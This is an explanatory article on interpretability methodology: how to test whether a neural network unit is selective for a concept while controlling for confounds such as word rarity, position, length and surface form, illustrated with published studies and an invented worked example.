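# Controlling for confounds when testing whether a neural network unit is concept-selective

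## What the test claims, and what can imitate a selective unit

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. Interpretability research studies what those numbers represent, often one at a time. A unit is one scalar coordinate inside a network. It may be a neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for one input at one position. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher has to specify the token at which to record it, called the read position.

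A unit is selective for a concept, such as a sentiment, a disease or a threat, if its activation is systematically higher or lower on inputs that contain the concept. The obvious test is to label inputs by whether they contain the concept, then compare the unit's average activation on the two groups. But sentences about diseases, for example, also differ from other sentences in word frequency, length and phrasing. A unit that responds to any of these properties will also pass this test.

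### The sentiment unit

One of the best-known claims about a single unit comes from a model that nobody had trained to recognise sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which processes text in order and carries a running state forward, only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units. They used its state at the end of a text as a summary of that text and fitted a simple classifier to labelled reviews, with a penalty (L1) that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. One unit stood out when they inspected the remaining weights.

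A histogram of that unit's final activation on IMDB film reviews had two humps, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the authors held the unit at +1 while the model generated text, the reviews came out favourable. At −1 they came out unfavourable, though they sometimes contained a favourable sentence.

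From the gap of 0.58 points Radford and colleagues inferred that this one number held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. That does not follow, and Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed as much. They took the unit away from the classifier and trained the classifier again. Accuracy on IMDB slipped from 92.28% to 91.77%; on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit alone. The other units added little to the sentiment unit because they carried much of the same information. (This deletion left the language model itself untouched, so it has no bearing on whether the model relies on the unit when it writes. The experiment with the unit held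 at ±1 does.)

Donnelly and Roegiest also appended the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence of the Treebank. The accuracy of the classifier using all final-state features fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely above chance. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one extra word hardly changed accuracy, but ten lowered it to 50.30%. These figures are for the whole final state, not the sentiment unit alone, but they make it likely that an activation recorded at the end of a text depends heavily on the last few words. Later work has moved away from single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of large language models one direction, a fixed weighted combination of many units, captures most of the sentiment.

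### Three claims under one name

"This unit is selective for sentiment" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The bare difference: the unit's average activation differs between inputs with the concept and inputs without it.
- The like-for-like difference: the activation still differs among inputs that are alike in every other respect.
- Use: the network uses the unit for the concept, so that a change to the unit changes what the network does with the concept.

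The two-humped histogram supports the bare difference, and the generated reviews are evidence of use, but neither establishes the like-for-like difference, which is the claim a confound threatens. A nuisance covariate is any measured property of the input, other than the concept, that may drive the activation. It becomes a confound when it does affect the activation and also differs between inputs with and without the concept. For example, if a unit responds to rare words, and texts about diseases contain more of them, the unit's activation will be higher on texts about diseases. The bare difference is then real, and the researcher's only mistake is attributing it to the concept.

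A unit's selectivity is also poor evidence that the network uses it. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured the selectivity of units in image classifiers, then ablated each one by clamping it to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. The rank correlation between selectivity and this drop was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to reduce performance less.

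Other experiments do find that a network uses what they remove. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for valence (pleasant against unpleasant) impaired the read-out of sentiment in three language models, by as much as 37.2 percentage points in one of them, while removing random directions of matched size did not. But such a result does not replace the like-for-like comparison. A network might use a unit for rare words, and removing that unit would then impair its handling of medical text even if the network had no disease detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for measuring one quantity and reporting another. Its example is reporting that a network computes a concept because a classifier can decode that concept from the network.

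Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, ask for hypotheses with a stated null outcome. For the like-for-like claim, the null outcome is that, among inputs matched on everything else that affects the unit, its average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present.

### An imitation in the wild

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to "reasoning features". The researchers compared activations on written-out reasoning with activations on general web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest standardised differences, which would count as reasoning features by the usual criterion. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained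 no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, responded at least weakly to the insertion.

For 248 of the features that had not responded in the insertion test, a language model wrote counterexamples: ordinary text that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features passed. The insertion result is firmer, because this second test is severe: the language model had up to ten rounds to find a handful of failures, and it is unclear how many units of any kind would pass. The paper limits its conclusion to single features and leaves open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many.

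They also give a reason to expect such imitations. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises every non-zero entry. A word like "wait" looks the same each time, so one entry can represent it with little penalty. The reasoning around it takes many forms and breaks up into small contributions that the penalty removes. In their simplified model, at a fixed penalty, the surviving part of this varied signal shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions the signal occupies. Real training is more complicated, but the model explains why a sparse unit might be more likely to pick up a confound than the reasoning itself.

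### Confound, mediator, harmless correlate

Only some differences between the two classes are confounds, and a small causal diagram helps identify them. For a test of disease selectivity, the diagram has four points: the word the researcher picked, whether it names a disease, how rare it is, and the unit's activation. Arrows run from causes to effects. The choice of word determines both whether it names a disease and how rare it is, so an arrow runs from the word to each of these. If the unit responds to rare words, another arrow runs from rarity to activation. The researcher is testing for an arrow from disease to activation.

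Even if this last arrow is missing, disease and activation will still be associated, because a path leads from disease back to the choice of word, then to rarity and then to the activation. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) calls this a back-door path, and holding rarity constant blocks it. Rarity is not a common cause in the strict sense, because it does not make a word the name of a disease. The epidemiology paper *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* allows for this by defining a confounder as a common cause of exposure and outcome "or a proxy for such a cause".

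A mediator lies on the path from the concept to the activation. For example, a unit in an earlier layer might detect diseases and feed the unit under test. The earlier unit's activation rises with the concept and drives the later activation, so it shows the same correlations as rarity, but holding it constant would erase a genuine effect. With sentiment, the mediators can be words in the text itself. A reviewer who loved a film writes "wonderful", and a network can detect the reviewer's pleasure only through such words. Matching favourable and unfavourable reviews on their number of happy words therefore removes much of the sentiment along with the supposed nuisance.

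A harmless correlate differs between the classes but does not affect the activation. For example, if the disease names come from the end of the researcher's word list, list position correlates with the concept, but the network never receives the list. Adjusting for list position introduces no bias, though it can make the estimate less precise. Leaving out a property that affects the activation but is equally common in both classes also introduces no bias, and including it makes the estimate more precise.

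*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that confounding and mediation can produce the same regression coefficient, so the data alone cannot tell these cases apart. The decision has to rest on how the inputs came about and on what exactly the researcher is claiming. A researcher who says that a unit responds to diseases means more than that it responds to rare words, since a unit that responds to rare words would also respond to the names of obscure birds and obsolete tools. Rarity should therefore be controlled for, even though one could argue that it is a mediator because disease names are rare as a result of people seldom writing about diseases.

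### Where the randomness comes from

When a researcher measures a trained network's activations, the randomness comes from the draw of inputs. The network itself is deterministic once its weights are fixed and any random processes used in training are switched off, so the same input gives the same activation every time, apart from rounding. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this point about causal effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. An experimenter can compute a component's exact effect for one fixed input and one fixed alteration of it, but can only estimate the average effect over a population of inputs from a sample. The same is true of a unit's average activation.

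Every result holds for a particular population of inputs, and the researcher has to say which. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and among sentences from novels, they were about people pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Someone who tested only the Quora questions would have concluded that the neuron was selective for song titles. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

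The t statistic, the p-value and Cohen's d are enough for a first comparison of two classes. The t statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which is the typical amount the estimate would vary from one draw of inputs to the next. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the two classes have the same average activation in the population. Cohen's d is the difference between the two class means divided by the pooled standard deviation (SD) within the classes. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Unlike t, d does not grow with the number of inputs.

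### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers so that we know the truth about the unit in advance. A researcher suspects that a unit in a language model responds to diseases, and collects 200 disease names and 200 everyday nouns. All 400 words are distinct, and each appears in one sentence.

Let Z be the rarity of a word, defined as minus the base-10 logarithm of its frequency. A word that makes up one in ten thousand words of running text has Z = 4, and one in a million has Z = 6. Within each class Z has an SD of 1, and its mean is 2 higher for the disease names, which are thus typically a hundred times rarer than the everyday nouns. The activation follows a simple rule:

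activation = 0.25 × Z + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and SD 0.5

The noise stands for everything else about the words and sentences that affects the unit's activation, not for randomness in the network. Here it is unrelated to Z and to the concept. The rule contains no term for disease, so the concept has no effect on the activation.

The researcher, who does not know the rule, compares the two averages. Any one draw of words would scatter a little around these values:

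| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |
| SD within each class | √(0.25² × 1² + 0.5²) | 0.559 |
| Cohen's d | 0.5 / 0.559 | 0.89 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.559 × √(1/200 + 1/200) | 0.056 |
| t | 0.5 / 0.0559 | 8.9 |

The effect is large by convention, and the p-value is far below one in a trillion. In the main experiments of Ma and colleagues, the mean d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so this unit is comparable to their candidates.

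The arithmetic and the p-value are correct. The researcher is right to reject the null hypothesis of equal averages, because the unit's average activation in this population is higher for disease names. Among words of equal rarity, however, the difference would be zero, and an adjustment for rarity should recover that result.

Rarity has only a modest influence on the unit, accounting for a fifth of the variance in activation within a class (a correlation of 0.447). But the classes lie two SDs apart on rarity, and when a covariate acts linearly, the d it induces is the correlation multiplied by that gap, 0.447 × 2 ≈ 0.89. A modest influence can therefore produce a large apparent effect if the classes differ enough on the covariate. More data would not expose the mistake. With 800 words in each class, d would stay at 0.89 and t would double to about 17.9.

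## Choosing inputs that separate the concept from its correlates

The researcher in the invented example could keep the 400 words and subtract the influence of rarity statistically, or collect new words so that the diseases and the other nouns are equally rare. Collecting new words is more work, but it gives a more precise answer from the same number of words.

### The precision that matching buys

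Suppose the unit does respond to diseases, though only modestly. Let D be 1 for a disease name and 0 for any other noun, and let the rule be

activation = 0.25 × Z + 0.2 × D + noise

with the same noise as before (SD 0.5). The true concept effect is 0.2. The raw difference between the original classes is now 0.7, of which rarity contributes 0.5.

To match on rarity, the researcher pairs each disease name with an equally rare non-disease noun, for example an obscure disease with an obscure bird. The rarity term cancels within each pair, leaving only the noise, so the standard error of the average difference is 0.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.05.

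The researcher can instead keep the original words and adjust for Z by fitting a regression that estimates the effect of D with Z held constant. The correlation between D and Z makes this estimate less precise. Across all 400 words, the variance of Z is 2, of which 1 lies within the classes and 1 comes from the difference between the class means. The squared correlation between D and Z is therefore 0.5, and the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.5) ≈ 1.41, to 0.071.

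| Comparison of 200 and 200 words | Average estimate | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, no adjustment | 0.7 | 0.056 | 12.5 |
| Original words, adjusted for rarity | 0.2 | 0.071 | 2.8 |
| Words matched in pairs on rarity | 0.2 | 0.050 | 4.0 |

A test at p < 0.05 would miss this effect about 19% of the time with adjustment and 2% of the time with matched pairs. Adjustment would need 800 words to be as precise as matching with 400. It also requires a correct model of how rarity affects the unit. A linear model is correct here because the invented rule is linear, but a real unit might respond only to words beyond some level of rarity. Pairing words of equal rarity cancels the effect of rarity whether or not it is linear.

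### Templates and corpus text

A template is a hand-written sentence with a slot, such as "They were talking about ___ again." The researcher puts each disease name and each control noun into the slot and records the unit's activation there. The surrounding words and the slot's position stay the same, so any difference in activation must come from the fillers. Besides meaning, the fillers also vary in rarity, spelling and number of tokens, so the researcher still has to match the disease names and control nouns on these properties.

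The result also holds only for that sentence, and another template may give a different result. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this for circuits, the sets of internal connections that matter most for a task. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 1,000 prompts in which it had to make a verb agree with its subject, and identified a separate circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, although a person would say the task was the same throughout. Circuits also depended on the template in the two other tasks they tried, and in a second model. The experiment did not test single units for selectivity, but a unit that belongs to only one of these circuits could easily look selective under one template and inert under another.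 Using ten templates is better than using one, but ten is still a small sample of the possible phrasings.

Natural text from a corpus is varied, but when a researcher collects passages with and without the concept, the two sets also differ in ways the researcher did not control. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe the same problem in reward models, networks that give a chatbot's response a single score. If the negative responses in a dataset happen to contain more typos, part of the difference in average reward may come from the typos.

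Corpora also differ, so BERT's neuron 221 looked like a detector of song titles in one and of dated events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's representation of a sentence which of their four corpora it came from. They also asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, 14% of random sets, and 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of all the neurons. A consistent theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special, and an easy test is to check whether the theme holds in a second corpus.

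Corpus text therefore supports only the claim that the unit activates differently when the concept is present than when it is absent, and only for text of the same kind. This is enough to use the unit as a detector on such text.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two inputs differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. They share a topic, a length and most of their wording, while the base text varies from pair to pair. The average within-pair difference in the unit's activation is the average effect of the edit across those base texts. It is the effect of the concept only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the unit.

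Pairs can also test a suspected confound directly if neither input contains the concept and only one contains the correlate. Ma and colleagues did this in their insertion test, adding tokens associated with reasoning to text that contained no reasoning. The mean Cohen's d for the change in feature activation ranged from 0.521 to 1.471 across their combinations of model, layer and dataset, so a few inserted tokens could shift the features about as much as the original contrast between reasoning and web text. The comparison somewhat favors the tokens, because the researchers chose those that most activated each feature and tried several ways of inserting them.

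Writing pairs of texts by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else, but the rewrite usually changes other things too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, in whichever direction it changed the sentiment. Comparing originals with rewrites would then mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of corrected spelling.

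Their remedy is to rewrite twice. A negative review becomes a positive one, and the language model then turns this positive version back into a negative one. The researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling. For a text y that starts without the attribute, the estimate of the effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w. For a text that starts with the attribute, the order of the rewrites is reversed, and averaging over all texts gives the overall effect.

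Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately from the attribute under test. The procedure needs only a number for each text, so it could use an activation instead of the reward, but the second assumption is then harder to believe. A sparse-autoencoder feature is usually zero, and a typo can lower its activation only in texts where the feature was already active, so the effect of typos depends on whether the concept is present.

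### Crossing word and meaning

A factorial design uses every combination of the values of two or more factors. The preprint *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) applied this design to a confound that affects much of interpretability research. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" both when it means a lender and when it means the side of a river. The network may represent two unrelated concepts with one neuron, or the neuron may detect the word "bank" regardless of its meaning.

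They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. The word "fall" serves as an illustration:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "fall" (season) and "fall" (season) | "fall" (season) and "fall" (tumble) |
| Different word | "fall" (season) and "autumn" | "fall" (season) and "church" |

Ait Hou and Hwa took sentences from SemCor, a corpus in which people have marked the sense of each word. They selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences for each. At the last token of the target word, they recorded the activations of neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They then measured the overlap in activations between each pair of sentences, mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

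In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlap was highest for pairs that shared both word and meaning, followed by those that shared only the word, only the meaning, and neither. In LLaMA-2-70B, the overlap averaged 0.117 across layers for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning.

Their lexical contribution ratio puts this on a common scale:

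R_lex = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

Each M is the mean overlap for pairs that share what its subscript names. If the word and the meaning make additive contributions w and m to the overlap, then R_lex = (w − m) / (w + m), so a ratio of zero means they contribute equally. The word's share of the overlap is (1 + R_lex) / 2, not R_lex itself, despite the ratio's name. In GPT-2 the ratio was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

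Some of this is unavoidable, because a word always enters the network as the same vector, called its embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the ratio from the embeddings alone and argue that the networks do more than pass this similarity on. The evidence for that is thin, since only the first layer of GPT-2 exceeds the 0.71 its embeddings give, and in the two bidirectional models (BERT and ELECTRA) even the first layer falls below the embeddings. A simpler reading is that the network starts from the word's identity and gradually adds its meaning.

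In the same preprint, Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual neurons. They selected "form detectors", neurons that responded consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to others, without using any information about the word's senses. They classified 67.3% of these in GPT-2 as insensitive to meaning because Cohen's d between the two senses was below 0.5. Only 0.1% had a d above 2. With about ten sentences per sense, a neuron with no preference would have a measured d below 0.5 only about 70% of the time. The 67.3% figure is therefore compatible with nearly all form detectors being insensitive to meaning, but the classification of any single neuron is unreliable.

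The problem persisted with sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for a word, depending on the layer and the autoencoder, responded about equally to both of its senses. One GPT-2 feature responded this way to 232 different words, among them "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". A public database had automatically labelled it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa cite the feature as an example of encoding word form, but it is stronger evidence against the label than for their explanation. A feature that fires for 232 unrelated words doesn't identify any of them, and because this one was active on 47.5% of all inputs, it would fire for both senses of many words whatever it represents.

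The same design works for a single unit, with its mean activation in each cell instead of the overlap. For the suspected disease unit, the researcher could use "thrush", "shingles" and "cold", which each name an illness and something else. Comparing thrush the infection with thrush the bird holds spelling, tokens and word frequency constant. Adding disease names that have no second meaning, along with names of birds and building materials, shows whether the response extends to other words. The surrounding sentence still has to differ, because only context distinguishes the two meanings, so a unit that responds to medical surroundings would also pass the test.

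Numbers allow a similar test, because "17" and "seventeen" have the same meaning but share no tokens. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, took neurons that respond most to numbers of a particular size and correlated each neuron's responses to numbers in digits with its responses to the same numbers in words. The average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families. Randomly chosen neurons in the same models reached 0.30 to 0.51, so only the excess over that baseline is evidence that the selected neurons track magnitude in particular.

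### Generated inputs with a declared distribution

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, another preprint, Wilam (2026) draws the concept's surroundings at random from a written list of factors, at rates measured in real text. A template would fix those surroundings at one arbitrary choice, and a corpus would leave them uncontrolled. Wilam's method is easiest to apply to programming languages, where a parser can determine each token's role exactly. Wilam tests it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, using Python constructs such as the "for" loop.

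1. List the factors that vary around a construct, such as variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs, and measure how often each value occurs in a reference corpus. Here the corpus was 253,398 public Python files. A program then draws each factor at these rates and logs every draw.
2. Generate three sets of prompts. Set A contains the target in its role, such as "for" at the start of a loop. Set B contains the same token out of that role, for example in a comment, a text string or part of a name. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any target.
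3. Record every neuron's activation at the first token of the target in sets A and B.
4. Express each activation x in units of the neuron's ordinary variation, z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀. Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and SD over set C at the same kind of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it stands.
5. Subtract the neuron's mean z over set B from its mean z over set A. The result is one number per neuron, and the list of these numbers is the calibrated concept profile.
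6. Draw sets A and B a second time and compute a second profile. The distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine similarity)), is the noise unit for that construct.

An entry of 2 in the profile means that the neuron's response to the role is two of its ordinary standard deviations higher than its response to the token alone. Only the target and its role are fixed, and everything else varies at known rates, so the result is an average over a population that another researcher can reproduce. Each set had 720 prompts per draw, made by placing eight versions of the construct in 90 surroundings. The two draws have independent surroundings but share the same eight versions, so the noise unit doesn't include variation between versions. Wilam estimates that variation separately by resampling the versions.

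Every profile comes with nine checks. Two compare the real profile with a null and are pass-or-fail, and the other seven determine which claims the researcher has to restrict.

| Check | What it measures | Result for OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the draws | Cosine similarity of the two profiles | Median 0.986 |
| Convergence | Prompts needed to come within a cosine of 0.99 of the full profile | Median 56 of 720 |
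| Length | Neurons whose response changes in longer prompts | Median 2.4% of a construct's neurons; over 5% for eight statements |
| Re-weighting | Shift when the mixture of surroundings changes | Median 2.34 noise units |
| Calibration | Whether the stated intervals are wide enough | Correct at the median; too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Whether A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs | Outside the planned limit for all eight constructs checked |
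| Shuffled labels (null) | Real profile against those from randomly relabelled prompts | Passed; median 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Split halves (null) | Real profile against the difference between two halves of one set | Passed; median 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Floor | Shift when the lower limit on σ₀ changes | At most 0.035 noise units |

The re-weighting result is the best argument for declaring a distribution, because somebody who assembles prompts by hand chooses one mixture of factors without recording it. When Wilam changed only the proportions of the logged factors, keeping the model and the constructs the same, the typical profile moved more than twice as far as it did on a fresh draw. Only four of 188 profiles stayed within one noise unit. The noise unit is small, so the shift is more modest in absolute terms, and the re-weighted profile still had a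 median cosine of 0.91 with the original.

Eight statements were sensitive to prompt length, most of all "with" (55% of its neurons) and "for" (49%). Part of this sensitivity came from the method, because lengthening a prompt moves the target to a later position, where the standardisation uses a different μ₀ and σ₀. When Wilam held μ₀ and σ₀ fixed, six of the eight statements were still sensitive, and the figure for "with" was still 40%.

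The companion check found that the generator had failed to balance neighbouring constructs between sets A and B. The share of prompts containing any given neighbour was supposed to differ by at most 0.15, but the largest gap for each of the eight constructs ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Re-weighting set B to close the gaps moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 noise units and that of "with" by 5.50. No weighting of the existing prompts could close the gaps for "if" and "while", and the other four constructs lacked the necessary recordings. The profiles of all eight constructs therefore partly reflect their neighbours.

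Wilam also applied the method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. The cosine similarity between the two draws was about 0.71, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 at every trained checkpoint. High agreement between repeated measurements is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless it clearly exceeds the agreement found with random weights.

For each construct, Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries in the profile, called its carriers. The "for" of a loop and the "for" of a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) shared about a quarter of their carriers. An indented loop and an unindented one, whose "for" the model represents by two different tokens, shared about half. Chance would give 5%. Here a shared role matters more than a shared token, as one would expect from a method that subtracts the token's own contribution through set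 B. Ait Hou and Hwa's result looks like the reverse, but they measured overlap with that contribution still included.

To test whether the carriers affect the model's predictions, Wilam set their activations to zero in 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token. At the end of training, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by a further third. Early in training, the difference was 0.06 nats. For eight of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers at the end of training raised the error more than removing any of 320 random sets. The random sets are a lenient comparison, because the carriers of "for" tend to carry many other constructs too, so removing them might harm almost any prediction. Removing the carriers of a different construct would be a stricter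 control.

The neurons that carry a construct also change during training. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) removed neurons from a model trained on two trillion tokens that had carried a construct at 84 billion tokens. The effect was indistinguishable from removing a random set of neurons. A list of selective units therefore applies to one checkpoint of one model. Wilam's results all come from a single model and a single programming language, and they have not yet been replicated on a second model.

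### What matching costs

The researcher in the invented example used new words to form the matched pairs. Suppose the pairs had to come from the original 400 words instead. If rarity is normally distributed within each class and the class means are two SDs apart, the two distributions overlap by only about 32%, so about 63 of a possible 200 pairs could be formed. The standard error would rise to 0.089 and t would drop to 2.2, which is worse than adjusting for rarity across all 400 words. Matching can therefore be worse than adjustment when it requires discarding inputs, though it is better when it guides which inputs to collect.

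The surviving pairs would also be unusual, matching the most familiar diseases with the least common everyday nouns, and the result would apply only to them. Ait Hou and Hwa faced a version of this problem because only 251 of their 407 words had a usable synonym in the corpus. Verbs made up 69% of the words with a synonym and 50% of those without. They compared how much overlap words in the two groups lose when their meaning changes and found no significant difference in any model (the lowest p-value was 0.13). This is reassuring but does not prove the groups are the same.

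Tight control also produces strange text. In one of the film reviews that GPT-4o rewrote for Reber and colleagues, it kept the opening, where the reviewer gives the film "a 2 instead of a 1", but changed the second sentence to call it the best movie. The review now contradicts itself, so a unit's response to it may be a poor guide to the unit's response to ordinary praise. A sensible precaution is to check that activations on the constructed inputs fall in the range found on natural text, and that the difference in activation between the classes has the same sign on both.

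Researchers can match inputs only on factors they have thought of. In a medical trial, random assignment balances the groups on average even for properties that nobody measured, but a researcher cannot randomly assign a word to be the name of a disease. Random draws can balance a word's surroundings, as in Wilam's method, but not the properties of the word itself. Many disease names end in "-itis" or "-osis", for example, and the names of obscure birds do not. A unit that detects these endings would pass a test comparing the two sets of names, even if they were perfectly matched for rarity.

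Matching the classes on one property can worsen the match on another. If the rare control nouns are mostly compounds, such as the names of birds and tools, they may have more tokens than the diseases, although the original everyday nouns had fewer. After matching, the researcher should therefore compare the classes on every measurable property, including those not used for matching, and adjust for small remaining differences by regression. Wilam found the mismatch in companions only by counting what the finished prompts contained, instead of assuming that the generator had met its target.

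## Measuring token frequency, position, length and surface form

To compare the classes on every measurable property, the researcher needs a number or category for each property. In text, four nuisance covariates come up in almost every test: how common the token is, where it appears, how long the text is, and how the word is written. The token's surprisal under the model is a fifth candidate.

### Token frequency

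In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found final-layer neurons, which they called token-frequency neurons, that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. Changing such a neuron's activation makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, or the reverse.

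"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" measures how much of a neuron's effect on prediction error comes through token frequency. It mainly studies Pythia 410M, because that model's training corpus, the Pile, is public and its tokens can be counted. Subtracting the average log frequency from each token's log frequency gives a direction in the space of logits. The paper fixes each neuron at its average activation and measures the change in prediction error, then repeats this while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. If much of the change disappears, the neuron works largely through frequency. The paper also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

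One of these neurons, 23.417, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to actual token frequencies, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

The experiment concerns the frequency of the tokens the model might predict next, so it does not establish that these neurons respond to the rarity of the current token, which is what matters in the invented example. The evidence for this is less direct. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) fitted linear regressions that predicted 58 properties of words from the activations in each layer of ten models. Word frequency was easiest to recover in early layers, and emotional and sensory properties in later ones. The regressions used a whole layer at once, so they do not show that any single unit tracks frequency, but frequency information is available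 to the units of later layers.

Frequency should be log-transformed because word counts span many orders of magnitude. Adding one to each count first gives unseen words a finite value. If the researcher in the invented example adjusted for raw frequency instead of Z, and Z is normally distributed within each class, the adjustment would remove only a few percent of the spurious difference of 0.5. This is because a handful of very common words would dominate the raw scale, with nearly all the diseases close together at the bottom.

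Word frequency and token frequency can differ greatly. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split "osteomyelitis" into "oste", "omyel" and "itis". The word is rare, but "itis" occurs in many other words and may be fairly common. A unit in an early layer might respond to the frequency of the token, and a unit in a later layer to the frequency of the word, so it is safest to record both.

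Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually have to take word counts from another source. Tikhomirova and Wulff, for example, describe their words by their rank in SUBTLEX-US, which counts words in film and television subtitles. Disease names such as "osteomyelitis" are rare in film dialogue, but the Pile, a training dataset, includes abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Subtitle counts would therefore exaggerate how rare disease names are in such training data, probably by more than they do for the names of birds or tools. Because the error differs between classes, pairs matched on subtitle counts would still differ in their training-data frequency. Repeating the analysis with counts from a second, very different corpus shows whether the result depends on the choice of corpus.

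### Position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a token's position whatever the text says. They used the OPT family of models, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and texts of T = 2,048 tokens. For each neuron they computed the mutual information between the position and whether the neuron was active:

I = (1/T) × Σ [ f_p × log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) × log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

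The sum runs over all positions p. f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the same share computed over all positions. If the neuron is active equally often at every position, I is zero. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if I exceeded 0.05.

Some of these neurons were active within certain ranges of positions and inactive outside them, whether the text was an encyclopedia article, a mathematics problem or program code. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model together covered every position. Larger models depended less on absolute position. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) followed the same procedure and found similar neurons in GPT-2, concentrated in the first three layers.

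The mutual information threshold of 0.05 misses some positional neurons because they are rarely active. A neuron that is active only at the first five of 2,048 positions has a mutual information of just 0.017. Neurons of roughly this kind prompted Voita and colleagues to study position. Many sparse-autoencoder features are just as rarely active, so a plot of average activation against position is a better check than a fixed threshold.

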